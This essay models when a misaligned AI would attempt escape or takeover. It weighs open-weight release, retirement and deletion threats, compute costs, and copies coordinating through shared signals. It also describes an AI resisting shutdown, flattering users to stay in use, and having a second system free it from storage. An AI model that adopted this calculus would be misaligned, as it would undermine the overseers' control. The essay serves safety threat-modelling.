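Nobody has measured how a model's chance of escaping or taking over changes as the model ages. Suppose that it halves every year:

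p(t) = p(0) × 2^(−t), so p′/p = −0.69

The AI loses by waiting even at h = 0, the lowest a hazard rate can be. An AI with a 4% chance now would have 2% after a year and 1% after two, even if every copy survived and no one retrained any of them. With the retirement hazard of 0.46, the value of waiting shrinks at a rate of 1.15 per year. Open release can at most remove that hazard, which would slow the rate to 0.69.

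This treats obsolescence as a gradual fall in p. A rival that took over completely would end the AI's opportunity at once, so the chance of that is part of h. An open release doesn't remove this hazard either. If some other system had a 20% chance each year of taking irreversible control, h would be 0.22 for both open-weight and closed models.

Falling odds of success make an AI hurry only if an attempt is worth making to begin with. If the penalty for failure is c = 0.25, an attempt is worth making only when its chance of success is above 20%. An AI whose chance starts at 30% and halves each year reaches 20% after seven months, so obsolescence gives it a deadline well before the end of a closed model's usual service life. An AI that starts at 10% has no deadline, because its chance is already below the threshold and keeps falling.

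### How an old model could gain power

The halving assumption could be wrong. A model's power also depends on the software around it, the computers that run it and the people who use it, and all three can improve while the weights stay the same. For example, people may use a model mainly for chat when it first comes out. A year later, someone may write a program that lets it keep notes, check its own work and operate a browser. The same weights could then complete tasks that they couldn't before.

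Computing is also getting cheaper. Mozilla found that the price of using the cheapest GPT-4-level model had fallen about 60-fold in 45 months, halving roughly every seven and a half months. If the cost of running an old model fell that quickly, the budget for one copy would pay for 60 copies in less than four years. But part of the fall comes from newer models that do the same work with less computing, and they don't make the old model any cheaper to run. Prices can also rise, as they did in August 2026, when DeepSeek more than doubled its output price.

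Cheaper computing would matter most for a model that few people can run today, such as Kimi K3. If ordinary companies could afford enough memory for it in 2030, the model might run in far more places, including some with no monitoring.

Open-weight models can also spread quickly because of their low prices. In the DeepSWE test, GLM-5.3 cost an average of $3.99 per task, compared with $13.41 for Claude Fable 5. According to Mozilla, DeepSeek's models took first place for requests on OpenRouter in August, ending Google's 51 weeks at the top. A misaligned open-weight model could gain users this way for some time after its release, which would give it more chances to act.

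These gains and losses can go into the same equation. Suppose better tools and wider access raise p at a rate of 0.9 per year, while stronger rivals and defences lower it at a rate of 0.69. The net growth rate is 0.21, so an open-weight model that waits a year multiplies its expected success by 1.23. A closed model that also faces a retirement hazard of 0.46 has a net rate of −0.25 and keeps only 78% of its expected success. In this case, publication would remove the pressure to act. If tools and access contributed only 0.5, the net rate for the open-weight model would be −0.19, and it would also lose by waiting.

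How far an open release removes the deadline depends largely on whether the AI's plan requires it to beat anyone. If the plan is to run a small business, write persuasive essays or copy itself to a few neglected servers, the model needs to be good enough for the job, and better tools help with that. Gaining control over governments or other AIs requires it to be stronger than systems that benefit from the same tools and cheaper chips. Those improvements help an old model against people who don't use AI, but rarely against a newer AI.

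The old model can keep up only if someone trains it further. A derivative could have newer skills and the original's goals, but the experiments on fine-tuned models leave open whether those goals would survive the training. The original also has no control over who trains the copy or for what purpose.

### Was survival ever the issue?

The argument so far assumes that a closed model loses its chance when its developer retires it. The August 2026 post *Future agents shouldn't care about being undeployed for misbehavior* disputes this. OpenAI had stopped running one of its models after an incident involving Hugging Face but had not deleted the weights. Some people on social media suggested that future AIs would learn a dangerous lesson from this. They had in mind a parable in which a state punishes both lateness and treason with death, so anyone who is late might as well rebel.

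The post replies that the parable doesn't fit, because developers soon stop running nearly all their models, even well-behaved ones. A model that avoids misconduct gains perhaps a year of service. If it has goals for the real world, the long future after that year matters far more. The post argues that the best futures for such a model are mostly ones where people avoid building a hostile superintelligence and still have the model's weights. The model should therefore want people to stay in control, and shouldn't much mind being out of service in the meantime.

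If this is right, an open release removes a deadline that never mattered much, because a closed model in storage would have the same reason to be patient as an open-weight one.

But the argument assumes that somebody will eventually do something the stored model wants, which is plausible only for some goals. *Do not delete your misaligned AGI*, an earlier forum post about artificial general intelligence, identifies such goals using the idea of a "concave" agent, one that could get most of what it wants from a small amount of resources and protection. One example is an agent that cares only about the wellbeing of the people its sensors show it, whether or not they are real. Its developer could satisfy it with a simulation of happy people. Another is an AI that wants a reward number with a fixed maximum. Its developer could let it set the number to the maximum and keep the computer running.

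For example, suppose a stored AI has a 50% chance of being revived by people who will give it a modest reward. If a concave agent values that reward at 0.9, on a scale where a successful takeover is worth 1, waiting is worth 0.45 to it. A takeover attempt with a 10% chance of success is worth 0.1, so it prefers to wait. Now take an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and values the modest reward at 0.001. Waiting is worth 0.0005 to it, so it prefers the attempt. The August argument therefore holds only for the first AI, although both have the same weights policy and the same chance of revival.

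According to the earlier post, such AIs may not be common. Keeping copies improves relations with misaligned AIs only if early ones are concave, don't mind interruption, face some risk of getting caught when they escape, and can't be identified by a reliable test for misalignment. The post considers it pretty unlikely that all four conditions hold, but recommends keeping the copies anyway because storage costs almost nothing.

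### One company's promise or many strangers' choices

An AI has different grounds for expecting a future if its weights are public than if a company stores them privately. A closed model depends on one company to keep its weights, protect them and one day run them. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights for as long as the company exists. *Do not delete your misaligned AGI* proposes that surviving AI companies should take over a failed company's archive, which would fit on a backpack's worth of encrypted drives. No company currently has to do this.

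The copies of a popular open-weight model don't depend on any one holder, but no holder owes the model anything. Thousands of people may keep the file without ever running it. Those who do run it may use it for purposes the AI would dislike, and they can also retrain it into something else.

A company is also much better placed to reward good conduct, because it can keep a record of what the model did in service and later judge whether it cooperated and how much it gave up by doing so. Someone who downloads the weights gets the model as it was at the end of training, with no record of what any copy did afterwards. If a copy confessed to a security flaw in 2026, a stranger who started another copy in 2040 might never hear of it.

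An AI that hopes for a modest reward from people who keep their word may be better off in a trustworthy company's archive than on the open internet. If the AI doesn't trust the company, or expects people to refuse what it wants, public copies are worth more to it.

### Scattered copies and an AI that can't act

A stored file can't act, so an AI that values outcomes gains nothing from the storage itself. The running copies may not help it much either, because even a million of them are far less coordinated than an organisation of a million members. One copy might sort invoices in Lisbon while another helps a student in Seoul. Neither can see what the other is doing, and neither keeps any memory of its work unless its user has set that up.

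One reply is that somebody else could act on the stored model's behalf. A commenter on *Do not delete your misaligned AGI* described an AI that builds a second system, which takes over and then releases the original from storage. The post proposed preventing the archive from sending large amounts of data over the network for reasons of this kind. If the weights were public, the second system could download the original without breaking into an archive. But it would need a reason to do so, and if it pursued exactly the same goal, it would have little need for the weaker original.

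Another reply is that identical copies can act alike without communicating. If one copy reasons that it should wait for a certain signal in the news, others with similar instructions may reach the same conclusion. But this plan works only if every copy keeps to it. Suppose a thousand copies have the tools to do something dangerous, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of acting too early because of an odd prompt or an error in its reasoning. If they fail independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one acts within the year. Their combined hazard rate is 1 per year, more than twice the retirement hazard that publication removed.

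A failed, premature attempt by one copy of an open-weight AI wouldn't end the model, because nobody can recall the other copies. The model would lose most of its secrecy, though, because the attempt would warn everyone running those copies, and researchers could examine the same weights to find out what had happened. A closed model also runs in many copies at once, but its developer can see them all and stop them together.

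### Losing retirement as a sanction

When a closed model misbehaves, its developer can take it out of service everywhere. Publishing the weights removes that option and may make an attempt more attractive to the AI. If failure would end all service and the loss from failure, c, is 0.25, the AI will try only if its chance of success is above 20%. If other copies will keep running regardless and c falls to 0.05, the threshold is under 5%. An AI with a 10% chance of success would try only in the second case.

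The August post gives a reason to doubt that early retirement was ever a strong sanction, since it takes away only the remaining months of service. It matters more to an AI that gets something from its current work, or whose chance of success depends on its current access.

Deletion is a harsher threat, and it can backfire. *Do not delete your misaligned AGI* argues that misaligned AIs have more reason to deceive people and to risk an escape if they expect to be deleted once their goals are discovered. Public weights remove both the threat and this added incentive, because an AI knows that its weights will survive even if it confesses.

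But the developer also loses something to bargain with. The earlier post proposes preserving AIs that cooperate, and that doesn't reward a model already stored on thousands of disks. The developer has to offer something else. One commenter suggested a commitment to restart every obsolete AI every so many years, so that each could expect to keep getting computing time indefinitely. An open-weight model might still value this, since stored copies don't guarantee that anyone will run it. The developer could also promise money to a cause the AI favours, as in Redwood Research's proposal.

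Whoever runs a copy can still impose other sanctions. A company can disconnect it from email, cancel its payment card, restrict its tools or replace it with another model. If the AI's plans depend on that company's systems, this may disrupt those plans as much as retirement would. These sanctions affect only one deployment at a time, and only where the operator notices the misconduct.

### Wanting to continue and wanting an outcome

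Two AIs can respond to the same release in opposite ways if one values its own continuation and the other values something in the world. If an AI wants only for its weights to exist, publication almost fully satisfies that wish and leaves it little else to pursue. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* lists continued existence, along with reward and approval, among the drives that developers could satisfy with few resources. An open release might satisfy the drive for continued existence as a side effect.

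"Continuation" could also require the current process to keep running. *Do not delete your misaligned AGI* calls an agent a "patternist" if it doesn't mind being frozen, stored as information and resumed later on another machine. A patternist can treat a century on a disk as a pause. An AI that isn't a patternist may care about the process running now, on this hardware, with the memory of this conversation. For that AI, a copy running elsewhere would be someone else, so publishing the weights doesn't help it, and its deadline could be the end of the session.

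Many AIs would fall between these cases. For example, an AI might accept interruptions but want to run as much of the time as possible. It would run less if users lost interest, so its best response may be to stay useful and well liked. That could lead it to flatter its users or make itself hard to replace, which is a milder problem than a takeover attempt.

An AI that wants paperclips values its own survival only as a means to making them. It can accept becoming obsolete if a newer model would make paperclips just as readily. Otherwise, it needs a copy that can act and still has a chance of succeeding, and a million idle copies would help it no more than one idle copy would.

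### Where the deadline goes and where it stays

The table sets out how a public release would affect different kinds of AI, assuming that they know about it and reason well.

| What the AI wants | Its situation | Deadline after an open release |
|---|---|---|
| To finish its current task | any | it had none before |
| To have its weights exist | many people hold copies | disappears |
| To be run as much as possible | users are moving to newer models | weakens, and now depends on users |
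| To keep its present process going | its session will end | stays |
| A modest reward from people | its developer has made a credible promise | weak already, and changes little |
| An outcome its successors also want | newer models will pursue it | weak already, and changes little |
| An outcome only it wants | its odds improve slowly as tools and access grow | disappears or weakens |
| An outcome only it wants | its odds are falling but still justify an attempt | stays |
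| An outcome only it wants | its odds never justify an attempt | it had none before |

The accounts of a hurried takeover attempt concern the AIs in the last three rows. For them, an open release matters most when slow progress is possible, as it might be for a model with a modest plan and a growing range of tools. A more ambitious plan depends more on beating newer systems, so having permanently available weights helps less. A model as far behind as Llama 2 could remain available indefinitely and never get a chance to succeed. A model close to the frontier today has its best odds in the months after release, when it is least outdated and the fewest people have studied its weights.
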